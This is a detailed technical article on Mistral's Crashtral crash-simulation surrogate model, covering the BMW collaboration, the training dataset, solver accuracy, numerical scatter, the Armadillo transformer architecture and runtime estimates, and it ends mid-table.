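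More than 30 researchers and engineers came with the company. Mistral (2026) planned to add them to its science and applied AI teams that month and to make Linz one of its offices. Brandstetter is now Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering. He presented Crashtral to the press with Neil Ashton, the vice president of computational engineering.

On 27 May, Mistral (2026) defined "physics AI" as surrogate models that give an answer in seconds on a single graphics processor. It listed crashworthiness as one use in the car industry, along with aerodynamics, battery cooling and motor design. Mistral stressed that physics AI differs fundamentally from a language model trained on simulation data, in both network design and training. It also said that one model should serve a whole family of designs, and that engineers should keep their solvers for verification and unusual cases. Crashtral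 fits this description closely.

According to the same post, this class of model transfers between industries if engineers retrain or fine-tune it on the relevant physics. Dotson reports that Brandstetter was more cautious in December, warning that one model may be difficult to use across many engineering fields. A model that works well for crashes may therefore not suit chip design or aerospace. Both statements can be true, because a network design can work in a new field even when its trained parameters are of little use there.

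### What BMW's project does

BMW announced its partnership with Mistral on 28 May, according to MarkLines' *BMW partners with Mistral AI, France to transform crash simulation with AI*. BMW is providing an archive of more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from its virtual crashes, and Mistral is contributing its experience in training models.

Together they are building what BMW calls a Large Industry Model, an AI system that learns from the engineering and simulation data of one industry. In July, BMW Group (2026) said such a model can identify, for example, where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress, and which anomalies engineers should examine more closely. BMW describes it as a copilot for its engineers and says it will not replace them.

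BMW demonstrated the idea with an assistant named "Crash Intelligence". Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* explains that engineers normally search several databases and technical documents. With the assistant, they ask a question in ordinary language, and it retrieves the relevant simulation data, summarizes it and adds context from earlier tests. Auffray reports in *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* that BMW is already considering similar models for aerodynamics, robotics and production.

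The BMW assistant saves engineers time in understanding crashes that a solver has already computed. Crashtral instead predicts how a design that nobody has simulated will behave in a crash, without the hours a solver needs. A carmaker could use both, since an engineer who can predict thousands of crashes in a day will need help sorting through them.

### Is there a link between BMW and Crashtral?

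Mistral does not seem to have trained Crashtral on BMW's archive. Razzaq reports that all the simulations in Mistral's dataset use public vehicle models. Dotson describes the training data as "petabyte-scale", which recalls BMW's archive, but Mistral's own simulations could plausibly take up that much space. The public dataset CarCrashNet uses at most 8 gigabytes per full-vehicle crash. At that rate, the roughly 55,000 crashes in Mistral's dataset would fill about 440 terabytes, and Mistral generally used larger meshes.

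Crashtral may have a looser connection to the BMW work. Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, presents the launch as building on months of work with carmakers, including the BMW partnership, but does not say what Crashtral took from that work. According to the summary on the news aggregator Ground News' page *French AI Firm Mistral Announces Deals with BMW, Airbus*, BMW is a launch customer for a set of Mistral tools for industrial engineering, including physics surrogates based on Emmi's technology, and will use them for crash simulation. If that is right, BMW may want predictions as well as analysis, although its own announcements describe only the analysis.

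A Chinese article, *宝马和Mistral合作的碰撞AI项目，现在落地到哪一步了？* (车型图鉴, 2026), says BMW is very likely among the companies evaluating Crashtral. It gives no evidence, and a notice at the end states that an AI generated the text. The firmest link so far between Crashtral and the BMW project is that Mistral works on both.

### The launch

Mistral and BMW appeared together again on 2 December at the Tech Creators summit in Paris. With Siemens and five other European companies, they called for wider use of AI in product development, according to Faisal. Mistral announced Crashtral the next day.

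Mistral places Crashtral in its "Forged" family, a line of specialised models for companies in very technical fields. The family already included Timestral and Clipstral. Judging by its name, Timestral probably works with time series, such as sensor readings. Clipstral appears to be a multimodal embedding model, which turns different kinds of media into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Crashtral is the first in the family to predict physics.

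The first version is an early preview for customers and partners. Anyone can try an online demo with two modes. In one, the visitor picks a vehicle and compares Crashtral's prediction with the finite element simulation of the same crash. In the other, the visitor changes a vehicle's design and sees Crashtral's prediction for the new variant. Both show the deformation, stress and plastic strain as the crash unfolds. The comparison mode is more useful for judging accuracy, though Mistral chose the vehicles and a few examples cannot replace a proper test.

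Mistral has promised to publish Crashtral's weights (its trained parameters) on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2027. Companies will then be able to download the model and run it themselves. They will also be able to fine-tune it with Mistral's staff through Mistral Forge, a commercial service for adapting models to a customer's data.

This division makes business sense. Crashtral is far less accurate on an unfamiliar vehicle without fine-tuning, so most carmakers that download the free model will want to adapt it before they rely on it. Some have the staff to do this themselves, and the others are potential customers for Forge.

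### Who is testing it

Faisal names three companies, and they have got to quite different stages:

- Stellantis is testing Crashtral against its own crash data.
- Tata Motors, the Indian carmaker, is exploring a collaboration.
- Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company in the same group as Tata Motors, is evaluating the model for use in industrial workflows.

Of the three tests, only the Stellantis one, as Faisal describes it, compares the model with a carmaker's own crashes. It is also the most useful for judging how well Crashtral works in practice, because Mistral's training data contain only public vehicle models, while a carmaker's own simulations use its current designs, its own materials and usually much finer meshes. Mistral wrote at the launch that customers and partners were only starting to evaluate the model on their data, so it is too early to expect results.

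TCS has a commercial interest in the outcome. Rediff's *How TCS And Mistral Will Deliver AI Solutions Globally* (2026) reports that TCS partnered with Mistral in May to offer Forge to companies around the world. On 8 December, five days after the launch, Technuter's *TCS selected as the first systems integrator to bring Mistral’s Crash Dynamics* (2026) announced that TCS will be the first systems integrator for Crashtral, which means it will help carmakers fit the model into their existing software and procedures. A favourable verdict from TCS would therefore be weaker evidence than one from Stellantis.

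NVIDIA's known contribution is hardware. Razzaq reports that Crashtral runs on NVIDIA's data-centre processors, and that one H200 can predict a single moment of a crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes in 9 seconds. NVIDIA develops its own crash surrogates, such as GeoTransolver, but neither Razzaq nor Faisal describes the company as a partner in developing Crashtral.

### Why Mistral wants to publish the weights

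Mistral's main argument for open weights is that carmakers can use the model without handing over their designs. To predict a crash, Crashtral needs the complete mesh of the car, including its parts and the connectors between them. For a car still in development, that mesh is close to a full description of its structure, and few carmakers would want to upload it to another company's servers. Fine-tuning requires even more data, because the carmaker has to supply many variants of the design and the crash results for each.

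A carmaker with the weights on its own computers can do all of this in-house. Dotson reports that Mistral wants manufacturers to be able to run and further train the model on their own infrastructure without exposing their data to an outside AI provider. Ashton described engineering as "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data".

The argument is sound for running the model, since a company that already owns a computing cluster for crash simulation can afford the few graphics processors the model requires. It is harder to assess for fine-tuning through Forge, where Mistral's staff take part. Mistral says customers will retain control of their data, but that can mean anything from training entirely on the customer's machines to a contract that limits what Mistral may do with the files. A cautious carmaker would ask which applies. It would also have to keep the fine-tuned model private, since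 anyone with a copy could use it to learn something about how the company's cars behave in a crash.

Mistral markets its other products to manufacturers as "sovereign AI", meaning that the customer controls the data, the models and the computers they run on. Mistral says ten large companies in the automotive, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries chose it for engineering work on these terms in 2026, including five of Europe's ten biggest industrial firms. Crashtral gives Mistral a specific product to offer such customers, and because the weights are public, their engineers can try the model on confidential designs before signing a contract.

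## The 55,049 simulated crashes behind the model

Digital copies of real cars are free to download from NHTSA and the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis (CCSA) at George Mason University, so Mistral did not need any carmaker's confidential designs to build its training set. Mistral used ten of these vehicles to simulate 55,049 full-vehicle crashes in the open-source solver OpenRadioss. Razzaq reports that the simulations took about 12 million core-hours.

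According to Faisal, Mistral's technical report calls this the largest crash dataset reported to date. The word "reported" matters, since a carmaker that runs 2,000 virtual crashes a week would pass 55,000 in about half a year. But it is far larger than the two earlier public datasets of complete cars, for which Elrefaie and colleagues give these figures:

| Dataset | Full-vehicle crashes | Vehicles | Nodes per vehicle | Impact speed |
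|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashtral | 55,049 | 10 | 0.7 to 2.7 million (pre-training) | 56.3 km/h |
| SHIFT-Crash | 5,183 | 1 | 0.38 million | one fixed speed |
| CarCrashNet | 825 | 3 | 0.28 to 0.98 million | 50 to 64 km/h |

### What each crash cost

The 55,049 crash simulations took twelve million core-hours, an average of 218 per crash, or 1.7 hours on 128 cores. Running the whole set on 10,000 cores would take 50 days. At an assumed four cents per core-hour, the computation would cost about half a million dollars. Mistral also avoided the licence fees of a commercial solver by using OpenRadioss.

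The average is low given the mesh sizes. CarCrashNet's Silverado has just under a million nodes and needed 298 core-hours per crash, while Mistral's pre-training meshes have up to 2.7 million nodes. It isn't clear from the published figures why the average is low, but most of the 55,049 crashes may have used the smaller meshes, or Mistral may have had faster processors, used longer time steps or simulated a shorter part of the crash.

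These crashes are much simpler than the ones carmakers compute. The scaling estimate for one run on a production mesh of 20 million nodes is about 27,000 core-hours, more than 100 times Mistral's average.

### Which cars, and what changed between crashes

Razzaq does not name the ten vehicles and identifies the one in Mistral's single-vehicle test only as "Pickup 1". The public models include the Toyota Yaris, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Silverado and Dodge Neon. The Silverado's mesh is within the size range Mistral used for pre-training. The Neon and the coarse version of the Yaris have fewer than 400,000 nodes, so they are too small unless Mistral refined them. CCSA also publishes a detailed version of the Yaris.

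Razzaq also does not say what Mistral changed from one crash to the next. There must have been many variants, since the eight pre-training vehicles have about 5,000 crashes each. Mistral's online demo lets visitors adjust a car's design, so the variants probably differ in design. For comparison, Luminary varied the Yaris's crush-zone length, cabin length, width, roof height, and the thickness and yield strength of its front rails for SHIFT-Crash. CarCrashNet varies only speed and sheet thickness.

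These choices strongly affect how hard the crashes are to predict. Elrefaie and colleagues trained their CrashSolver model on both SHIFT-Crash and their own dataset, CarCrashNet, which use the same coarse Yaris. CrashSolver's root-mean-square error was 6.4 mm on 504 SHIFT-Crash test crashes and 21.8 mm on CarCrashNet's Yaris crashes. Relative to how far the nodes moved, the errors were 2.3 and 9.0 percent. SHIFT-Crash has about ten times as many training crashes of the car, all at the same speed, and either difference could explain much of the improvement. Crashtral's dataset has both advantages, so a lower error than CrashSolver's published results on CarCrashNet would not by itself show that Crashtral is the better model.

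### How Mistral divided the set

Mistral pre-trained the model on 39,824 crashes of eight vehicles. This left out 15,225 crashes, more than a quarter of the total, and two vehicles entirely.

Faisal describes two experiments that needed crashes outside the pre-training set. Mistral adapted the model to an unfamiliar truck in one, and to meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training in the other. If "ten times finer" means ten times as many nodes, each finer-mesh simulation would take at least ten times the computation, or about 3,000 core-hours for a vehicle like the Silverado. At that rate, 4,000 of them would use the entire 12 million core-hours, so they can be only a small part of the remaining 15,225 simulations.

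Other crashes were used to test the model. Razzaq mentions 128 held-out crashes for a measure of how hard the car slows its occupants. In *Mistral Crashtral*, an article written partly with AI tools, Schock (2026) mentions 873 test crashes of a pickup. Neither says whether these are among the 15,225.

### An input that never changes

Razzaq lists impact speed among Crashtral's inputs but also reports that every crash in the dataset happens at 56.3 km/h. These statements are compatible because a network can take speed as an input even if the value never changes during training. Mistral may have included it so that customers can later fine-tune the model on crashes at other speeds.

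However, the network cannot learn the effect of speed from such data. Suppose a very simple model predicts how far the front of a car crumples, in millimetres, as

$$d = wv + b$$

where *v* is the speed in km/h, and training sets *w* and *b*. If the right answer at 56.3 km/h is 563 mm, then *w* = 10 with *b* = 0 fits perfectly, and so does *w* = 0 with *b* = 563. At 64 km/h, the first pair predicts 640 mm and the second still predicts 563 mm. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other. A real crash at 64 km/h has 29 percent more energy than one at 56.3 km/h, so an engineer should not trust the preview version at a different speed without fine-tuning it on crashes at that speed.

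### Is the dataset really a petabyte?

Based on CarCrashNet's largest files, the dataset would be roughly 440 terabytes, somewhat below the "petabyte-scale" Dotson reports. The true size depends on the meshes and on how many moments of each crash Mistral saved.

In *CRADIPOR*, a study at the carmaker Renault, Chaillou, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) needed 167 gigabytes to store one simulated crash at 289 moments. Storing only 29 moments, which they give as the industrial standard, would take about 17 gigabytes per crash, so 55,049 crashes would fill about 920 terabytes. This estimate could be too high, because Renault's mesh may be larger than Mistral's. Adjusting the CarCrashNet estimate for meshes of 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes gives between 290 terabytes and 1.1 petabytes. "Petabyte-scale" is therefore a fair description of the solver's output, though Mistral may have trained the model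 on a much smaller extract.

### How well OpenRadioss matches a real crash

The software company Altair released OpenRadioss, the open-source version of its commercial crash solver Radioss, in September 2022. OpenRadioss can read LS-DYNA input files directly, as OpenRadioss' *Camry Impact Model in LS-DYNA® format* demonstrates with CCSA's Camry. This makes it convenient for public vehicle models. But two solvers can compute different crashes from the same file because they handle contact and other details differently.

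Elrefaie and colleagues checked OpenRadioss on the Yaris before they built CarCrashNet. They simulated the car hitting a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h and compared the results with LS-DYNA and with published figures from physical tests:

| Quantity | OpenRadioss, coarse mesh | OpenRadioss, detailed mesh | LS-DYNA, coarse mesh | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force on the wall | 655 kN | 630 kN | 588 kN | about 550 kN |
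| Duration of the force | 68 ms | 80 ms | 78 ms | about 100 ms |
| Peak internal energy | 153 kJ | 143 kJ | 143 kJ | no figure |
| Peak contact energy | 18.9 kJ | 14.1 kJ | 8.8 kJ | no figure |
| Energy error at the end | 10.2% | −1.0% | −2.8% | no figure |

Internal energy is mostly the energy the metal absorbs as it deforms. Contact energy comes from surfaces pressing or rubbing against each other. The energy error is the share of energy the computation has wrongly gained or lost.

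With the detailed mesh, OpenRadioss came within 7.2 percent of LS-DYNA on peak force and within 0.5 percent on internal energy. But the LS-DYNA run used the coarse mesh, so this comparison reflects differences in both solver and mesh. When both solvers used the coarse mesh, peak force differed by 11 percent. Contact energy differed far more, by 60 percent with the detailed mesh in OpenRadioss and by over 100 percent with the coarse one.

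Compared with the physical tests, the detailed OpenRadioss run had a peak force about 14.6 percent too high and a duration about 19.6 percent too short. These errors are consistent with each other, because the wall has to remove the same momentum from the car, so a shorter impact needs a larger average force. LS-DYNA had similar errors, with a peak force 7 percent too high and a duration 22 percent too short. This suggests that some of the error comes from the digital car or from the comparison itself. The physical figures are rounded, and the published duration of 100 ms may include the weak start and end of the impact, while Elrefaie and colleagues' definition of duration leaves out forces below 3 percent of the peak.

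The crumpled fronts look alike in both solvers, and Elrefaie and colleagues consider OpenRadioss suitable for predicting overall deformation, force and energy. They are more cautious about contact and about acceleration at particular points in the car, and they call for more checks of how far the structure intrudes into the cabin.

This check covers one small car. Mistral's other vehicles could match their physical tests better or worse, and its time step and contact settings would also affect the result. Mistral included only full-width impacts, but it does not seem to have lacked public models suitable for other kinds of crash. NHTSA's *Crash Simulation Vehicle Models* describes a project in which the engineering company EDAG simulated vehicles in full-width, moderate-offset and small-overlap frontal tests.

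### Crashtral inherits the solver's errors

The difference between Crashtral's prediction and a real crash has two parts. If *x* is the final position of a point on the car, then

$$x_{\text{Crashtral}} - x_{\text{real}} = (x_{\text{Crashtral}} - x_{\text{solver}}) + (x_{\text{solver}} - x_{\text{real}})$$

Training on OpenRadioss simulations reduces only the first part, no matter how many are used, and tests against other OpenRadioss simulations measure only that part.

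This is less of a problem for comparing designs. If the solver overestimates the peak force by about 15 percent for every variant of a car, the best variant still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong if the error affects some designs more than others, for example because a thicker rail pushes the engine into a contact that the solver handles badly.

A carmaker can correct part of the problem by fine-tuning Crashtral on its own simulations, which its engineers have already compared with physical tests. These simulations may come from LS-DYNA or another solver, and the model learns to match that solver's behavior. When Crashtral does badly on a carmaker's data without fine-tuning, some of the error may come from the change of solver rather than the unfamiliar car.

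### The same crash can end in different ways

Even a single solver can give different results for the same simulation, an effect known as numerical scatter. Chaillou and colleagues ran the same Renault simulation 15 times with identical settings, and the results differed. The simulation modeled a 65 km/h impact on the left side of the car's front.

The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 101. A solver that runs on many cores splits its sums among them, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Real solvers keep far more digits, so the first differences are tiny.

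Small differences between two simulations usually stay small, but one of them can decide whether a buckling rail folds left or right. The rail then hits different parts, and the two crashes move further apart. In *Reasons for Scatter in Crash Simulation Results*, Thole and Mei traced scatter in a BMW model to buckling of a long front rail, and a slight redesign of the rail made the results stable. In the Dodge Neon model, the cause was how the axle and engine block met.

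Chaillou and colleagues counted a node as scattered if its position along the length of the car varied by more than 5 mm between runs at the peak of the crash. They set the limit at a tenth of the distance the footwell is pushed in, which is the quantity an engineer wants to know and is about 50 mm in this crash. Some nodes exceeded the limit, but repeating every simulation to find them would take 10 or 20 times as much computing, so the researchers trained a neural network to recognise unstable nodes from their motion in an ordinary run.

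Scatter can reflect real behaviour as well as computing faults. Real cars also have small differences in sheet thickness and welds, and a rail that is unstable in the simulation may well be unstable in a real crash. Chaillou and colleagues point out that engineers can make a simulation almost repeatable with great effort, but this does not necessarily make its result more accurate.

For a surrogate, scatter sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose a node ends up at position *y*, which varies between identical runs with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the surrogate always predicts *p*, its average squared error is

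$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-p)^2$$

The best possible prediction is the mean, and its typical error is still *σ*. If a rail moves 40 mm to the left in half of the runs and 40 mm to the right in the other half, the best prediction by this measure is that it stays in the middle, although it does so in none of the runs.

The averaging can also be useful. Chaillou and colleagues show how an engineer who simulates two designs once each can pick the worse one because it had a lucky run. A surrogate trained on thousands of similar crashes averages out some of that luck, so its ranking could be more reliable than one based on a single solver run of each design. But the surrogate would also hide the instability, which an engineer would want to remove from the design.

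It is an open question how much of Crashtral's remaining error comes from scatter. Mistral could answer it by repeating one average crash fifteen times, which would take about 3,300 core-hours, less than 0.03 percent of the compute it used for the dataset.

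## How Crashtral turns a car mesh into a predicted crash

Mistral built Crashtral on a new network design called Armadillo, a transformer that works at several scales, from single nodes up to the whole vehicle. Armadillo divides the mesh into patches, exchanges information between patches, parts and connectors, and then works back down from parts to nodes to predict how each node moves.

### The input

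According to Razzaq, Crashtral takes as input the car's mesh, its parts and connectors, the impact speed and a time. If the time is 40 milliseconds, it predicts the state of the car at that moment of the crash. The parts presumably come with their sheet thickness and material, because a rail of 1.2 mm steel and one of 1.5 mm steel can have the same mesh. Dotson reports that Mistral wanted a model that generalises across materials and physical properties as well as shapes, and the model would need this data to do so.

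Crashtral has no input for the barrier, so an engineer can't specify an offset one. The model doesn't need this input for its training data, where every crash hits the same kind of wall. A carmaker could fine-tune it on offset crashes, but the new version would be limited to that one barrier unless someone also added an input for the barrier's shape and position.

### Cutting the car into patches

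Armadillo cuts each part into patches of at most 128 elements, and each patch becomes a token. A mesh of a million elements gives about 10,000 tokens, so an average patch has about 100 elements. The average is below the limit because parts rarely divide evenly and many small brackets have fewer than 128 elements. With 10 mm elements, an average patch covers about 10 by 10 centimetres of sheet metal.

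The cuts follow geodesics, the shortest paths along the surface of the mesh. In a square box-section rail 60 mm wide, the centres of two opposite walls are 60 mm apart through the air but 120 mm apart along the metal. If Armadillo grouped elements by straight-line distance, it could put pieces of both walls into one patch, even though the walls may fold in opposite directions. Measuring distance along the surface makes each patch a connected piece of sheet that tends to move together.

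The patches also make attention affordable. In its standard form, attention gives each token *i* a query *q<sub>i</sub>*, a key *k<sub>i</sub>* and a value *v<sub>i</sub>*, which are lists of numbers that the network computes from the token. The updated token *y<sub>i</sub>* is a weighted average of all the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

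Here *d* is the length of each query and key. The weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, and training determines which tokens match. A patch of the cabin floor might give high weight to the rail in front of it and almost none to the tailgate.

The network has to compute a weight for every pair of tokens. For a mesh of a million elements, the patches cut the number of pairs from a trillion to 100 million. At two bytes per weight, storing one set would take 200 megabytes instead of 2 terabytes, and a transformer computes many sets in each pass.

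Transolver reduces the number of pairs further, but all information passed between regions of the car has to fit through its 128 slices. Armadillo uses far more computation on attention but keeps separate tokens for thousands of places on the car. It also derives its patches directly from the mesh, whereas CrashSolver, the model from Elrefaie and colleagues, needs each part assigned to a structural group such as the rails or the pillars, an extra step for every new vehicle.

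### Patches, parts and connectors

Patch tokens attend to one another across the whole vehicle within a single layer, where message passing would need hundreds of layers.

Each part also has its own token, and the part tokens attend to one another. This takes little compute, since a car with 1,000 parts has only a million pairs. Part tokens are useful because many parts move largely as a unit. An engine block, for example, hardly deforms, but when it is pushed back it loads the wall behind it. A single token can represent that motion, whereas if the engine were split into dozens of independent patches, the network would have to infer from each one that they all move together.

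The third kind of token represents connectors, which include every weld and joint. Each connector token exchanges information with the patches that its weld or joint holds together. Razzaq calls this operation cross-attention, which means that tokens of one kind draw on tokens of another.

Crashtral adds connectors because geometry alone does not show which sheets are joined, even though the patches can already attend to each other. Two flanges a millimetre apart look almost the same in the mesh whether 20 spot welds hold them together or none do, but in a crash the unwelded pair can slide and open up. The connectors add many tokens. The public Chevrolet Silverado model has 7,136 spot welds, compared with the about 10,000 patches that a mesh of its size would produce.

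Razzaq mentions no dedicated component for contact, such as the block Curtosi and colleagues used to search for colliding surfaces at every step, so Crashtral probably has to learn contact through attention. A solver pushes two sheets apart when they meet, but a network trained only on examples can predict sheets that pass through each other or a bumper slightly inside the wall. Engineers can check the predicted shape for both errors.

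### From parts down to nodes

After the attention layers, each patch token contains information about the rest of the car. But one token has to describe about 100 elements, and the engineer needs the position of every corner. The part of the network that turns tokens back into positions is the decoder, and Armadillo's works from coarse to fine. Razzaq gives the order of the stages without formulas. In the simplest version, the displacement of node *i* is a sum:

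$$u_i = u_i^{\text{part}} + u_i^{\text{patch}} + u_i^{\text{bend}} + r_i$$

The first term moves the whole part rigidly, without changing its shape. Six numbers describe any rigid motion, three for the shift and three for the rotation. If *X<sub>i</sub>* is the node's original position, *c* the centre of the part, *R* the rotation, *I* the identity matrix (no rotation) and *T* the shift, then

$$u_i^{\text{part}} = (R - I)(X_i - c) + T$$

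The second term does the same for each patch, so that one end of a rail can move differently from the other. The third is a quadratic correction, which bends the patch. With *s*₁ and *s*₂ as the node's coordinates along the patch, measured from its centre, it could be

$$u_i^{\text{bend}} = a\,s_1^2 + b\,s_1 s_2 + c'\,s_2^2$$

where *a*, *b* and *c*′ each contain three numbers, one for each direction in space. The last term, *r<sub>i</sub>*, is a separate correction for every node.

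In this version, the patch terms need 15 numbers. A patch of 10 by 10 elements has 121 nodes, and specifying each node's displacement separately would take 363 numbers.

For example, a flat patch 100 mm across might travel backward with its rail and bend into a smooth arc with a radius of 200 mm. The rigid terms account for the travel, which may be hundreds of millimetres. Bending moves the edges of the patch about 6 mm out of the original plane. The quadratic term reproduces this shape to within about half a millimetre, and the node corrections only have to cover the remaining error.

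A sharp crease is much harder to reproduce. If the same patch folds at a right angle along its middle, the best combination of rigid motion and quadratic bending is still off by about 15 mm at the edges. The node corrections then have to supply the rest in the crumple zone, where engineers care most about the shape.

### Why this order suits a crash

Most of a car hardly deforms in a frontal crash. The Nissan Frontier in NHTSA's test lost up to 545 mm of its length at the front, so the cabin and everything behind it moved forward about half a metre after the bumper touched the wall, almost entirely as rigid motion. If a network predicted every node independently, it would have to produce nearly the same large number hundreds of thousands of times, and small inconsistencies would appear as dents in an undamaged roof. Armadillo uses a few numbers per part to move the roof as a whole, so the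 later stages only need to add small changes.

Those inconsistencies matter even though they are small. A 1 mm error is tiny next to a displacement of 545 mm, but if it affects only one of two nodes 10 mm apart, it can change the distance between them by 10 percent, far more than the strain at which steel yields.

This is also a good reason to predict stress and strain separately from displacement. According to Mistral, an element decoder predicts stress and strain for each element, and a node decoder predicts displacement. Calculating stress and strain from the predicted positions, as a solver does at each step, would require the distance between neighbouring nodes to be accurate to about a hundredth of a millimetre. Plastic strain also depends on how the metal deformed during the crash. A sheet that bent and was then pushed flat again has permanent strain even though its final shape looks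 undamaged.

The drawback is that this arrangement doesn't force the outputs to agree. Crashtral could predict a sharp fold with little plastic strain, or high strain in a panel that stays flat. Such a mismatch would be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong.

Crashtral predicts displacements for solid elements, such as those in bulky castings or foam, but not stress or strain. Razzaq also lists no output for broken welds, so an engineer would have to recognise a failed weld from a gap between two sheets.

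### Any moment in one pass

Crashtral predicts any moment of the crash directly from the undamaged car, so it avoids the build-up of errors in a step-by-step rollout. That build-up can be fast. Suppose each step of a rollout adds a new error of *ε* and enlarges the existing error by a fraction *g*, for example because a rail that folds in slightly the wrong place then hits the wrong bracket. After *n* steps the error is

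$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+g)^n - 1}{g}$$

If each step adds 1 mm of new error and the existing error grows by 10 percent per step, the total error after 20 steps is 57 mm. Without that growth, the total would be 20 mm if all the errors pointed the same way.

The engineer can also skip moments. Predicting only the final shape takes one pass, whereas a rollout has to go through every earlier step first. Training is simpler too, because the network can learn from one moment of one crash at a time.

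But predicting the wreck in one jump is harder than predicting the next few milliseconds, and the predictions for neighbouring moments can contradict each other. The plastic strain that solvers usually report can only grow during a crash, because it counts all the permanent deformation so far. Unless Mistral built in a rule to enforce this, Crashtral could predict 12 percent strain for an element at 40 milliseconds and 11 percent at 45.

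The claim that Crashtral can predict the crash at "any moment" also needs some caution. Faisal writes that the model tracks stress every five milliseconds. If the training data are spaced the same way, Crashtral must interpolate between those times. A car at 56.3 km/h covers 78 mm in five milliseconds, and a thin rail can buckle in that time. A prediction for 42 milliseconds may therefore look smooth but miss a change that the solver would show.

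### Training and the three sizes

Razzaq does not give the formula for the loss that Mistral used in training. Since Crashtral learns from solver results and predicts three quantities, the loss probably resembles

$$\mathcal{L} = \overline{\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert^2} + \lambda_\sigma\,\overline{(\hat{\sigma} - \sigma)^2} + \lambda_\varepsilon\,\overline{(\hat{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon)^2}$$

where *u* is displacement, *σ* is von Mises stress and *ε* is plastic strain. The hats mark predictions, and the bars mark averages over the nodes or elements. The weights *λ<sub>σ</sub>* and *λ<sub>ε</sub>* set how much stress and strain count. They are necessary because the quantities have very different scales. Stress in a crash reaches hundreds of megapascals, while plastic strain is usually well below 1, so without weights or some other scaling the network would learn stress and almost ignore strain.

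The details of the loss would help engineers judge the model. A plain average over nodes gives a finely meshed bracket more influence than a large, coarsely meshed panel. If the loss contains only displacement, stress and strain, training does not directly correct errors in acceleration, a weakness Nabian and colleagues suspected in their own loss.

Mistral trained Armadillo in three sizes. The last two columns are estimates that assume two bytes per parameter for storage and 16 bytes per parameter during training, a common figure that includes the extra numbers the training method keeps for each parameter.

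| Size | Parameters | Storage | Training memory before any car is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 29 million | 0.06 GB | 0.5 GB |
| M | 358 million | 0.7 GB | 5.7 GB |
| L | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB |

Even the smallest Crashtral model has about five times as many parameters as the largest network that Akhare and colleagues trained. The parameter count does not depend on the car, because a transformer applies the same parameters to every token. A mesh with twice as many patches requires more computation but no new parameters, so one model can accept vehicles with different numbers of parts and nodes.

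The model is small by language-model standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and its 3 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The car mesh takes up most of the memory when the model runs.

### Memory for a large mesh

One NVIDIA H200 can train the M model on a mesh of 30 million nodes, according to Razzaq. The chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so training can store less than 5 kilobytes per node, or about 2,300 two-byte numbers. A network that kept 1,000 features for every node would use that up in two or three layers. Armadillo can fit because its attention layers store features for each patch of about 100 elements.

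Training memory grows only in proportion to the size of the mesh, because modern attention programs compute the weights in small blocks and discard each block after use. They still compute every pair of tokens, so the time spent on attention grows with the square of the mesh size.

For larger meshes, Mistral splits the tokens of one car among several chips, a method called context parallelism. Four H200s can handle 60 million nodes, only twice as many as one chip. The increase is less than fourfold partly because some memory goes to copies and to data that the chips exchange, but the 60 million figure may also refer to the 1.5-billion-parameter model or be the largest mesh Mistral tried.

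These meshes are larger than most carmakers use today. Siemens' *Scalable vehicle crash design* reports that current crash models have 6 to 8 million elements and projects 26 million by 2030. Siemens sells software for running large simulations, so it has a reason to predict growth. Even a mesh of 26 million elements would fit on one H200 with the M model. Predicting a crash takes less memory than training because the network does not have to keep its intermediate results.

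### How long is "seconds"?

Mistral says Crashtral predicts a crash in seconds. For a mesh of 20 million nodes, Razzaq gives 9 seconds per frame on one H200, where a frame is the state of the car at one moment. A 100-millisecond crash with a frame every five milliseconds has 20 frames after the start, so the whole crash takes

$$20 \times 9\ \text{s} = 180\ \text{s} = 3\ \text{minutes}$$

With 20 chips it would take 9 seconds, because no frame depends on another. The total computation would be the same.

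The solver would need roughly 27 hours on 1,000 cores for a mesh of this size, so Crashtral, which takes three minutes on a single chip, would be about 500 times faster. Assuming the chip costs $4 an hour and each core costs $0.04 an hour, the prediction costs $0.20 and the simulation about $1,080. This leaves out the cost of training and fine-tuning, which a carmaker has to spread over all its predictions.

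Prediction time depends on how many frames of the crash the engineer needs. Predicting 29 frames, the industrial standard, would take a little over four minutes, and predicting one every millisecond would take 15 minutes. For a first screening, an engineer could request only one late frame per design and screen 1,000 designs in two and a half hours.

Crashtral runs faster on smaller meshes. If the time is proportional to the number of nodes, a mesh of 1 million nodes takes about half a second per frame and 9 seconds for the whole crash. A mesh of 7 million nodes, the middle of the range Siemens gives for today's meshes, takes about a minute. If attention dominates the computation, the time is proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and the 7-million-node mesh takes about 20 seconds. "Seconds" is therefore accurate for a whole crash on the kind of mesh Mistral used in pre-training,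 and for a single frame on the largest production meshes.

Razzaq does not say which of the three sizes the 9-second figure refers to, or whether it includes loading the mesh and cutting it into patches. Each design has to be cut only once. Saving the results also takes time, since they come to about 8 gigabytes for 20 frames with 20 million nodes, three displacements per node and two more values per element.

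### Do the patches grow on a fine mesh?

Mistral writes that Crashtral reduces a mesh of "millions of nodes to a few thousand tokens". That is too few tokens for a production car if each patch holds at most 128 elements. The table shows the minimum number of patches at that limit, assuming the mesh has about as many elements as nodes, which is roughly true of meshes made mostly of shells.

| Mesh | Elements | Patches, at least | Pairs of patches |
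|---|---|---|---|
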